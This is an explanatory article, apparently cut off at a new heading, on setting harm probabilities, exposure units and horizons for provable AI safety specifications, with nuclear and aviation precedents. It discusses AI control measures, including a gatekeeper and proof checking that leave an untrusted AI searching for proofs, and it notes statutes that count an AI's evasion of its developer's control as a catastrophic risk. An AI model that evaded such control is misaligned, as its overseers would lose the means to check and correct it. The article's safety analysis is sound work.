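# Choosing harm probability thresholds and time horizons for provable AI safety specifications

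## What a probabilistic safety specification says

A probabilistic safety specification is a mathematical statement that limits the probability of some defined harm. Engineers have long designed nuclear reactors and airliners to meet such limits. In recent years, some AI researchers have proposed applying them to AI systems too, with mathematical proof replacing much of today's testing. In conversation, people tend to shorten the specification to something like "the probability of harm is below one in a million", which omits most of the information needed to check it. Two engineers could both sign this short version for the same fleet of AI systems while assuming accident rates that differ by a factor of nearly 90 million.

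### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several research agendas under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and gives them a common three-part structure. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces evidence that outsiders can audit, in the best case a proof certificate.

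The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the AI's own output. Without one, a verifier can still prove facts about inputs and outputs, for example that slight noise in a meter reading never changes the AI's decision. To prove that shutting down a power station won't leave a hospital without power, the verifier also needs a model of the grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 8 covers procedures that work through the possible cases and come with a formula for how much they have not yet covered. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure in the world model is no higher than the number it reports. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a human to read. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a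 few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. People could therefore let a powerful AI they do not trust search for the proof, and trust only the checker.

Testing gives weaker assurance than a probabilistic safety specification. An evaluator gives an AI system a finite list of prompts, estimates the share of unsafe answers, and releases the system if the share is small enough. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objects that a clean result on the list gives very little confidence about prompts that are not on it. He would prefer a bound showing that an unsafe run has probability at most *p* per cent from every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. His diagram does not give *p* a value.

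### States, actions and trajectories

The simplest world model that can be used here is a Markov decision process. Each of its states records everything the model tracks about the world at one moment, which for a power grid might be the demand in each area, the output of each plant and which lines are down. Its actions are things like raising a plant's output or draining a battery. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

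A policy is the rule the AI uses to pick its actions, and a trajectory is one complete run through the states. The model, the policy and the starting state together determine the probability of every trajectory. The probability of harm is the total probability of the trajectories that contain the harm.

A toy grid shows the calculation. It has three states, normal, strained and blackout, and each step lasts six minutes. A normal grid becomes strained in the next step with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays normal. On a strained grid the AI can cut off a few factories, which brings the grid back to normal for certain, or it can wait. If it waits, the grid recovers with probability 0.9, stays strained with probability 0.099 and blacks out with probability 0.001. Suppose that the AI always waits, and follow the grid for three steps from the normal state. Three trajectories reach a blackout:

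- normal, strained, blackout: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001
- normal, normal, strained, blackout: 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000099
- normal, strained, strained, blackout: 0.01 × 0.099 × 0.001 = 0.00000099

Together they come to about 2 in 100,000. If the same AI starts on a strained grid, the blackout probability over three steps is about 1.1 in 1,000, more than fifty times as high. An AI that always cuts off the factories has a blackout probability of zero from either start, though the factory owners might consider the cutoff harmful.

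Guaranteed safe AI allows for richer models than this one. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the AI sees only observations, which may reveal the state imperfectly, and its policy may depend on all its past observations and actions. The world model may also return a set of probability distributions for the next state when nobody can justify a single one, as with human behaviour, their main example. A sound bound then has to cover every distribution in the set. If the toy grid's engineers knew only that the blackout probability under waiting lay between 0.0005 and 0.002, they would have to use 0.002, and the figure for three steps from normal would double.

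### The five parts of a harm bound

A usable bound needs a harm event, a harm threshold, an exposure unit, a horizon, and a world model with its starting conditions. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 copies of an AI dispatch power on an electricity grid, each deciding which plants run and how hard in its own area. Each copy takes 10 actions an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, so the fleet takes 87.6 million actions a year. The limit is one catastrophe in a million years for the whole fleet, where a catastrophe is a blackout that leaves at least 100,000 people without power for more than a day. The limit and the definition are assumptions for the arithmetic, not recommendations.

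The full bound is that, over one year of operation, the probability that the fleet causes at least one such blackout is at most one in a million, in the agreed model of the grid and for every state in which the operators would allow the fleet to start. Leaving out any part of this statement changes what the bound permits.

**The event.** A specification has to define "harm", because a fleet that meets the limit for national blackouts would break it many times a day if a flicker in one kitchen counted. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition that uses causal models. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents what people could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. The result depends on the default chosen. A two-hour power cut in a winter storm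 is a harm if the default is uninterrupted supply, but may not be if the default is what customers usually get in such storms. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the definition as a starting point and call its use in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Without a threshold such as "one in a million", the verifier could still compute the probability of a blackout, but a result of 0.3 would not settle whether the fleet may run. In the formal definition, the specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the system passes if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set". The threshold would define that set, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not give one. They write that the societal risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. Leaving the number open is reasonable for a framework whose examples range from code translation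 to household robots to the climate, but somebody has to supply one before any system can pass or fail.

A limit such as "below one in a million" needs an exposure unit, which specifies what the probability is measured per. The table gives the average number of catastrophes a year that the fleet could cause while staying just inside the limit.

| One in a million per | Units in a fleet-year | Catastrophes allowed, on average |
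|---|---|---|
| action | 87.6 million | 87.6 a year |
| hour of one copy's operation | 8.76 million | 8.76 a year |
| year of one copy's operation | 1,000 | one in 1,000 years |
| year of the whole fleet | 1 | one in a million years |

A fleet that blacked out a city every four days would satisfy the top row. A per-action bound would need a threshold of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to meet the limit in the bottom row.

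**The horizon.** Suppose that the bound names the whole fleet and leaves out the period. If the missing period is an hour, the fleet may cause a catastrophe about once in 114 years; if it is a year, once in a million years. It is easy to run the horizon and the exposure unit together. The unit is what the probability is per, and the horizon is how long the bound lasts. A threshold of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ per action meets the yearly limit only if it holds for all 87.6 million actions. With a horizon of one day, the proof covers the first 240 actions of each copy and leaves the other 364 days open. (Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deliberately short horizons, with a fresh verification before each redeployment.)

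**The model and the starting conditions.** If a proof models a grid on which two power lines never fail together, it is no evidence about a night when they do. Whether the system meets the limit also depends on whether the limit applies to the average over starting states or to each one. Suppose that one starting state in 200, the sort of winter evening that operators worry about, carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and the rest carry none. The average probability is 1 in 2 million, which is within a limit of 1 in 1 million. Dalrymple asks for a bound that holds for every starting state, and the probability on those winter evenings exceeds the limit by a factor of 100.

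Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably must be acting in a world that can be modelled accurately. This last argument shows at most that a good model could exist inside a capable AI, but a proof that people rely on needs a model that human auditors can read and believe.

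Under their method, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to satisfy its specification for *n* steps should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. On the grid, one copy takes 87,600 actions a year. With ε at one in a million, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.916, so for that one copy the chance that the model goes wrong at some point in the year could be about 8 per cent, far larger than a proven one in a million.

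### A published formula with two parts missing

Dalrymple's thesis contains an example of a harm bound in symbols. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v)(\text{AIController},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)(\text{DoNothing},\omega)\big) < 10^{-4}$$

Here ω is one complete way the unknowns (the weather, the demand, the faults) might turn out, Ω is the probability distribution over all such ways, and *v* ranges over people. The expression in brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so its average is a probability. The formula means that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone who would have been fine had the AI done nothing comes to harm under the AI controller.

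The formula specifies an event (though "Harmed" still needs a definition), a threshold and a world model, but no exposure unit or time horizon. For the grid fleet, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ allows an average of 8,760 harmful events a year if it applies per action, one every ten years if it applies per copy per year, and one every 10,000 years if it applies per fleet per year. Dalrymple offers the formula as an illustration of the kind of logic his tools should handle, so these omissions aren't mistakes, but a real specification that copied it would have the same gaps.

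"DoNothing" makes sense as a baseline for a delivery robot, which can stay in its shed, but not for an AI that dispatches power on a grid. If nobody dispatches power, there is a blackout, so nearly everyone a bad AI dispatcher harms would also have come to harm under "DoNothing". The formula would therefore accept an AI that blacks out the country. A grid specification would need a different baseline, such as the existing control room.

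### At least one harm, or how many

The 87.6 in the table is the expected number of harms, which is the average count over many imagined repetitions of the same year. It is not a probability, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. The cumulative risk is the probability that harm happens at least once over the whole horizon, across all the running copies.

For rare, independent harms, the probability of at least one catastrophe is almost equal to the expected number of catastrophes. An expected number of 0.001 a year, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.0009995. The two differ when harms occur together. Suppose that once in a million years a faulty software update reaches all 1,000 copies, and each copy then blacks out its own area. The probability of at least one catastrophe in a given year is one in a million, but the expected number is 1,000 times that, or one in a thousand. This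 fleet would just meet a specification that limits the probability to one in a million, but would exceed the same limit on the expected number by a factor of 1,000.

The probability of at least one harm is never larger than the expected number of harms, so a proof that the expected number is below one in a million also proves that the probability is below one in a million. Read literally, "one catastrophe in a million years" is a rate, and so a limit on the expected number, but most people who use such phrases probably mean the probability.

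### ARIA's programme and its change of course

Dalrymple wrote his thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a large public attempt to make bounds like these work in practice. The 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI systems help write the world model and the specification and search for the proof. The gatekeeper would let an autonomous AI through only if it passed. ARIA planned to fund tools, machine learning to adapt the most advanced AI models to the work, and applications, possibly including balancing electricity grids. Dalrymple hoped that success would help bring about an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

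The machine learning strand ended first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the needed skills without his funding. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA then dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, meaning software that runs physical equipment, and shifted its demonstrations to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

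In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million once meant for machine learning now goes to the tools. She also reports that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. The idea of a specification changed little. Ammann still describes specifications as probabilistic claims and counterfactual queries, such as a ceiling on how likely the system is to cause harm compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. She lists acceptable risk levels among the choices that affected people should have a say in.

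The new order of work affects how soon anyone will learn to choose harm thresholds and time horizons. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet links between pieces of critical infrastructure. A proof about a firewall can often show that the code behaves correctly on every input, which requires no harm threshold. Energy grids remain on Ammann's list of domains to take up as the tools mature, and the programme closes at the end of 2027.

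## Grading harms by severity and limiting how often each may happen

The limit on the grid fleet has a cutoff of 100,000 people, so it excludes a blackout that hits 90,000, and it treats a blackout across one city the same as one across the whole country. To fix this, a specification writer has to decide how much rarer a large disaster should be than a small one, which nuclear engineers have argued over since the 1960s.

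### Farmer's line

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety, proposed a chart for judging possible reactor accidents. It plotted the estimated frequency of an accident against its size, measured as the amount of radioactive iodine-131 it would release. Farmer drew a downward-sloping line on the chart, and an accident above the line was too likely for its size. Engineers call such a line a frequency-consequence curve. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a 1980 review by Griesmeyer and Okrent for the US Department of Energy, reports that Farmer also suggested an overall limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. Beattie (1975) later calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public from a reactor that just met the line, and suggested that it would be negligible.

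Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident must be. An accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer at a slope of −1, about 32 times rarer at Farmer's slope of −1.5, and a hundred times rarer at a slope of −2.

The running example gives one point on such a line. If the blackout in the fleet's limit would kill about 100 people, a figure assumed for the arithmetic, the limit allows an accident of that size at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. The table extends the line from that point to accidents that kill between 10 and 10 million people. Expected deaths a year are the frequency times the number of people killed.

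| Deaths in one accident | Yearly frequency allowed, slope −1 | Expected deaths a year | Yearly frequency allowed, slope −2 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
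| 10 million | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

At slope −1, every size of accident contributes the same expected deaths. At slope −2, nine-tenths of the expected deaths come from ten-death accidents, and the line allows a ten-million-death accident with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ per year, or about once in 700,000 times the age of the universe. The steeper line also allows ten-death accidents ten times as often, because both lines pass through the same point at 100 deaths, so anyone who steepens a line has to specify which point stays fixed.

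Analysts often plot deaths directly, as the annual frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. If *F*(*N*) = *C*/*N* for some constant *C*, accidents that kill between *N* and 10*N* people contribute *C* ln 10 expected deaths a year, about 2.3*C*, whatever *N* is. Each tenfold range of deaths therefore contributes equally, as in the table.

G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limits of this kind in the late 1970s, with one curve for early deaths and another for delayed ones. Griesmeyer and Okrent quote his reasoning that, for early deaths, the total risk from nuclear reactors should be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites. He assumed 100 British reactors and gave each a hundredth of the total. For delayed deaths he allowed a frequency 30 times higher, because he thought death in ten years' time preferable to death today.

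Counting deaths rather than curies captures how much more damage a release of a given size does beside a city than on an empty coast, which Farmer's chart does not show. However, it requires a more detailed world model. A verifier can determine from a grid model whether 100,000 people have lost power, but to determine how many of them die, it also needs a model of hospitals, heating and the weather. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) allows severity to be a quantity, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, or a harmful event, such as a successful cyberattack. It also notes that a threshold may be a single pair of likelihood and severity or several pairs, and that several seems to be much more common.

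### How steep the line should be

A line steeper than −1 expresses risk aversion to large accidents by limiting one accident with a thousand deaths more tightly than a thousand accidents with one death each. One reason to want this is that a disaster ten times as large can do more than ten times the damage, because hospitals fill up and the neighbours who would have helped are victims too. But the stricter limit costs money that might save more people if spent on preventing small accidents.

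Britain's Construction Industry Research and Information Association found in 1977 that society had historically been very risk-averse about large structural failures and had spent disproportionately to prevent them. Its formula for acceptable failure rates, as Griesmeyer and Okrent describe it, made the rate inversely proportional to the number of people in or near the structure (slope −1), then multiplied it by a "social criterion factor" of 0.05 for homes and offices and 0.005 for dams and places of assembly. The acceptable failure rate for a concert hall was therefore a tenth of the rate for an office block with the same number of people.

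Griesmeyer and Okrent report that in 1975 J. H. Bowen opposed a lower frequency limit for disasters because nobody could easily show that a plant met it. After a large accident, people would struggle to tell whether they had been unlucky or had accepted an analysis that badly underestimated the risk. Bowen proposed keeping the ordinary limit but requiring higher confidence, perhaps 99 per cent, that a plant met it wherever a catastrophe was possible. Proof changes part of this argument, because a bound of 10⁻⁸ may be no harder to check inside a world model than one of 10⁻⁶. But Bowen's doubt was about the analysis itself, and errors in a world model also affect any proof that relies on it.

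British practice settled for a while on the simpler slope of −1, and papers that Beattie and Farmer wrote with others between 1969 and 1976 used it for the line. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams also plot deaths against probability on a logarithmic chart, where a slope of −1 means a constant expected number of deaths a year, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of safety thresholds on an internet forum.

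A steeper line returned with advanced reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, wrote NEI 18-04 to guide companies that want to license them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed it in 2020. The horizontal axis of its chart is the radiation dose, measured in rem, that a person at the edge of the site would receive in the 30 days after a release begins. The line allows 1 rem once in 100 years, 25 rem once in 10,000 years, and 750 rem, which would kill almost anybody, once in 2 million years. The slopes between these points are about −1.4 and −1.6, close to the slope Farmer drew half a century earlier. The guidance treats the line as a target for measuring safety margins rather than a strict boundary between acceptable and unacceptable designs. It adds separate limits on the risk from the whole plant, since a plant could have many accident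 sequences that are each just under the line.

### Severity tiers for AI

Proposals for AI tend to replace the continuous line with a few tiers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines six levels of harm severity, each with a minimum number of deaths, a minimum financial loss and some examples for comparison.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
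|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | a bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | a plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | the Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | the Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | a third world war |

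The death figures come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270 and so on, with rounding. Each tier is therefore wider than the one below it, which Wisakanto and colleagues justify on the grounds that AI harms can cascade through society. Most of the money figures work out to $10 million per death. The fourth does not, but $400 billion would fit the pattern, so the published figure is probably missing a zero.

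Assessors place each harm scenario in a severity level and a likelihood band, most of them a factor of ten wide, and a grid converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Risk level 4 covers both 20 deaths at odds of 1 in 1,000 and 3.5 million deaths at odds of 1 in 100 million. The deaths rise 175,000-fold while the odds fall 100,000-fold, so the slope of the trade-off between them is close to −1, with no extra aversion to large disasters. The likelihood bands also leave out probabilities that a safety specification needs. The second-lowest band ends at 1 in 100 million and the lowest begins beyond 1 in a trillion, so none covers the 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ that even the gentler line in the grid example requires for its largest accidents.

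Some harms cannot be measured in deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level severity scale with separate columns for injuries, money, privacy, civil rights, democratic norms and unequal treatment. Its lowest level, "negligible", includes a brief local power cut. A specification writer can set separate thresholds for each kind of harm or convert them all into one unit. Wisakanto and colleagues use one unit, and in most of their tiers 300 people out of work for a year or more count about as much as one death. Using their tiers means accepting that equivalence.

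### What the statutes call catastrophic

California and New York have put severity thresholds into law. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people or $1 billion. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, explains that amendments replaced this with "catastrophic risk" and California's figures. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another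 firm's briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

On the six-level severity scale that Wisakanto and colleagues use, 50 deaths and $1 billion both fall in level 2. The scale's "globally catastrophic" category begins at 500 million deaths, ten million times the statutory figure of 50. A specification that rules out "catastrophe" without giving a number could mean either threshold.

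The statutes are also narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the scenarios that SB 53 covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. An AI dispatcher that misreads a storm forecast and blacks out a region has done none of these things, so the blackout would probably fall outside the definition however many people died. Neither state's law specifies a probability either. "Foreseeable and material" may be enough for a law about transparency and reporting, but a verifier can't check it. The statutes therefore give a specification writer a severity threshold for one tier, but the writer must find the probability limit elsewhere.

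### Writing the tiers as bounds

Once each tier has a threshold, the specification becomes a list of bounds that must all hold at once. Let *D* be the number of people who die in one year because of the fleet, *nᵢ* the floor of tier *i* and *pᵢ* its harm threshold. Then

$$\Pr\nolimits_s(D \ge n_i) \le p_i \quad \text{for every tier } i \text{ and every permitted starting state } s.$$

For the grid fleet at slope −1, three tiers could limit the probability of 100 deaths to 10⁻⁶, of 10,000 deaths to 10⁻⁸ and of 1 million deaths to 10⁻¹⁰. The verifier computes all three probabilities, and the fleet may run only if each is within its limit. The toy grid from the previous section had one blackout state, which is enough for one bound, but with three tiers the world model must track how far a blackout spreads and how long it lasts.

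If each tier covers accidents with at least a given number of deaths, the lower tiers include the higher ones, because every accident that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 100. A verifier that proves the probability of 100 or more deaths is below 10⁻¹⁰ has therefore proved all three bounds. If the tiers are bands, such as 100 to 9,999 deaths, a bound on one band doesn't bound the others.

Whichever form the tiers take, the bound has to cover the total from every cause. Under a 1978 proposal for licensing Canadian reactors, applicants would list the possible failures, predict the frequency and radiation dose of each, and add up the frequencies within each dose band. No sum could exceed the limit for its band. Earthquakes and sabotage proved hard to include. Wisakanto and colleagues instead report the highest risk level among the scenarios. That suits a report card meant to draw attention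 to the worst risk, but it would be a mistake in a specification. If a fleet has 50 separate ways to cause a blackout, each at half the limit, the highest is within the limit but the total is up to 25 times the limit.

If the line has slope −1, a single limit on expected deaths is enough to guarantee that a fleet stays within it. By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least *N* deaths is at most the expected number of deaths divided by *N*. A proof that the fleet causes at most 0.0001 expected deaths a year therefore limits the yearly probability of at least 100 deaths to 10⁻⁶, of at least 10 million deaths to 10⁻¹¹, and likewise for every size between. Beninson and Lindell's *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* calls this expected consequence the "detriment" and describes Farmer-type curves as a way to mark risks whose detriment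 exceeds a preset limit. The limit on expected deaths is stricter than the line, because a fleet that just meets the line at every size from 10 to 10 million deaths can cause around 0.0015 expected deaths a year, fifteen times as many. For slope −2, the same method works with the average of *D*² in place of the average of *D*.

The list of bounds is still easier to use when the model estimates deaths poorly, since each tier can be defined by an event, such as a regional or national blackout. People can also disagree about one tier at a time.

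### Boundaries, heavy tails and extinction

Grouping harms into tiers replaces the smooth line relating severity to permitted frequency with a series of steps. If one threshold covers every accident that kills 20 to 700 people, a software change that turned 30-death accidents into 600-death accidents would not violate any threshold. Narrower tiers reduce this problem. So does giving each tier the threshold that the line sets for its upper end, although that threshold is too strict for the less severe harms in the tier.

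The boundaries were negotiated and don't mark a natural break in severity. An earlier California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists a threshold of more than 100 people, the enacted law uses 50, and New York's figure changed in the same way. A phrase like "single incident" causes more trouble for a fleet of identical copies. If a faulty update causes 1,000 copies to black out their own areas over a week, and ten people die in each area, a lawyer could call this one incident with 10,000 deaths or 1,000 incidents with ten deaths each. Defining *D* as all deaths in the year avoids the dispute.

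Losses are harder to handle when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls so slowly with size that a few enormous events can make up most of the total. Suppose the fleet's real risk of causing 100 or more deaths is 10⁻⁷ a year, a tenth of the limit, but the risk falls with a slope of only −0.5. At 10,000 deaths it equals the limit set by the slope −1 line, and at 10 million deaths it is about 30 times the limit. A specification with a single tier at 100 deaths would still pass this fleet. If losses have no ceiling, a slope of −1 or shallower makes the expected total infinite. The later British reactor studies avoided this by assuming a largest possible release.

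Whether AI losses behave this way is an open question. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a toy model in which some quantity, perhaps computing power or the strength of an attack, fluctuates near a critical value. Below that value the loss is zero, and above it the system jumps to a new state with a large loss. Perrier derives a tail that falls as a power of the loss. The result depends on how the fluctuating quantity is distributed, and the derivation is untidy because the loss is largest just past the critical value at one step but grows with distance from it at another. The model uses no data. It gives a reason to bound the largest tiers directly instead of extrapolating from the small ones, but it supports little beyond that.

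Extinction, at 8 billion deaths, is the largest harm the line can cover. There, the slope −1 line from the grid example gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴ a year and the slope −2 line about 10⁻²². These limits depend almost entirely on a slope chosen for much smaller accidents, and there is no larger accident to check them against. They also count only people now alive, although extinction would prevent every later generation too. Tiers can hide this difference. The top level in Wisakanto and colleagues' scale starts at 500 million deaths, so a war that most of humanity survives has the same threshold as extinction. A specification meant to limit the risk of extinction needs a separate event for it.

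Some engineers would forbid that event outright instead of setting a probability threshold for it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the rest. They want the same for AI but think current systems are too opaque for this, so they call for research into provable components. In a world model, a deterministic guarantee means that no permitted sequence of actions and chance events reaches the forbidden state. The toy-grid AI that always cuts off the factories has such a guarantee against blackouts. The guarantee holds only in the model, though, so the chance that the model has left out a route to extinction still needs a number.

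## How nuclear and aviation regulators fixed their numbers

A specification writer can't use a line relating severity to frequency until someone fixes one point on it. In the grid example that point is an assumption, but reactor and aircraft regulators had to defend theirs. They mostly started with a risk that people already lived with, then set the limit at a small fraction of that risk or at least required that it not increase.

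### Starr on voluntary risk

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to work out from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. His *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity with a rough money value for their benefits. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from what they choose to do than from what others impose on them. He also thought they judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease.

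The factor of 1,000 is unreliable because Starr assumed that people accept any risk they live with, when they may never have heard of it or had any way to refuse it. His distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk has lasted, though. A household can't opt out of the AI that dispatches its electricity, so by Starr's reasoning the grid fleet should face a limit much closer to a power station's than to a ski resort's.

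*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the numbers Starr proposed for reactors in 1981. He set a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ per person on the yearly risk of death, about the level of routine living, and a design target of about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. The wide gap between the two left room for errors in the estimates. Starr expected plant owners to pursue safety mainly to protect their own investment, and wanted the regulator to concentrate on features that protect the public but not the plant, such as the containment building.

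### From a tenth of one per cent to core damage

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant. For two decades engineers designed reactors to withstand a list of hypothetical accidents under pessimistic assumptions. They had no method for calculating a plant's overall risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, then urged it to adopt numerical goals and drafted a trial set in 1980. One goal was based on a comparison with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than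 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and preferably fewer than two.

The NRC's final policy statement, in 1986, set its limits relative to everyday risks instead. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. Many in the industry had asked for 1 per cent. The commissioners chose 0.1 per cent because they judged it low enough that neighbours would have "no special concern", though they added that a plant above it would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk.

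In the 1980s an American's yearly risk of dying was roughly 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer, so the two goals come to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. Checking a reactor against these numbers directly requires modelling the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on the body, so designers work with two limits on the plant instead. Severe core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release, one that reaches people before they can leave, should occur less than once in 100,000.

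A little arithmetic links the two sets of numbers:

- With large early releases at 10⁻⁵ a year, the prompt-death goal holds if such a release kills a given neighbour with a probability of at most 1 in 20, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.
- With core damage at 10⁻⁴ a year, the cancer goal holds if an accident gives a given neighbour a fatal cancer with a probability of at most 1 in 50, since 10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

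Studies of American plants have generally put both probabilities lower, so the plant limits can stand in for the health goals.

The advisory committee had chosen 10⁻⁴ for a large-scale fuel melt in 1980, before this derivation existed. It chose that figure partly because it doubted that anyone could show a much lower one with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across the expected number of reactors, and arrived at the same 10⁻⁴. The NRC put the number in its 1982 and 1983 drafts but dropped it from the 1986 statement. In 1987 the committee brought it back in a hierarchy of goals, along with a new limit of one in ten on the probability that a core melt leads to a large release.

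Multiplied together, those two limits allow one large release every 100,000 years. The target one level above them in the hierarchy was one in a million years, following a guideline the commissioners had proposed in 1986. Later summaries also differ. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limit as 10⁻⁶, while the forum compilation *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives 10⁻⁵. The 10⁻⁶ figure comes from the 1986 guideline on large releases and the 10⁻⁵ figure from the later limit on early releases, so anyone who adopts "the NRC's limit" also has to adopt its definition of the event. The compilation also notes that the absolute limits are still based on American death rates from the 1980s. If the risk of accidental death fell by half, the 0.1 per cent goal would become twice as strict, but the working limits would stay the same.

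American regulators also give these numbers a smaller role than outsiders often suppose. The 1986 statement did not let the goals replace the NRC's regulations or serve as the sole basis for a licensing decision, although Behrens and Özcan write that operators must demonstrate that they stay within them. The advisory committee wanted the staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to judge individual plants. According to a later NRC paper, the goals have mainly influenced guidance on when to order upgrades at existing plants and how to use risk estimates in regulation.

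### Britain's tolerable region

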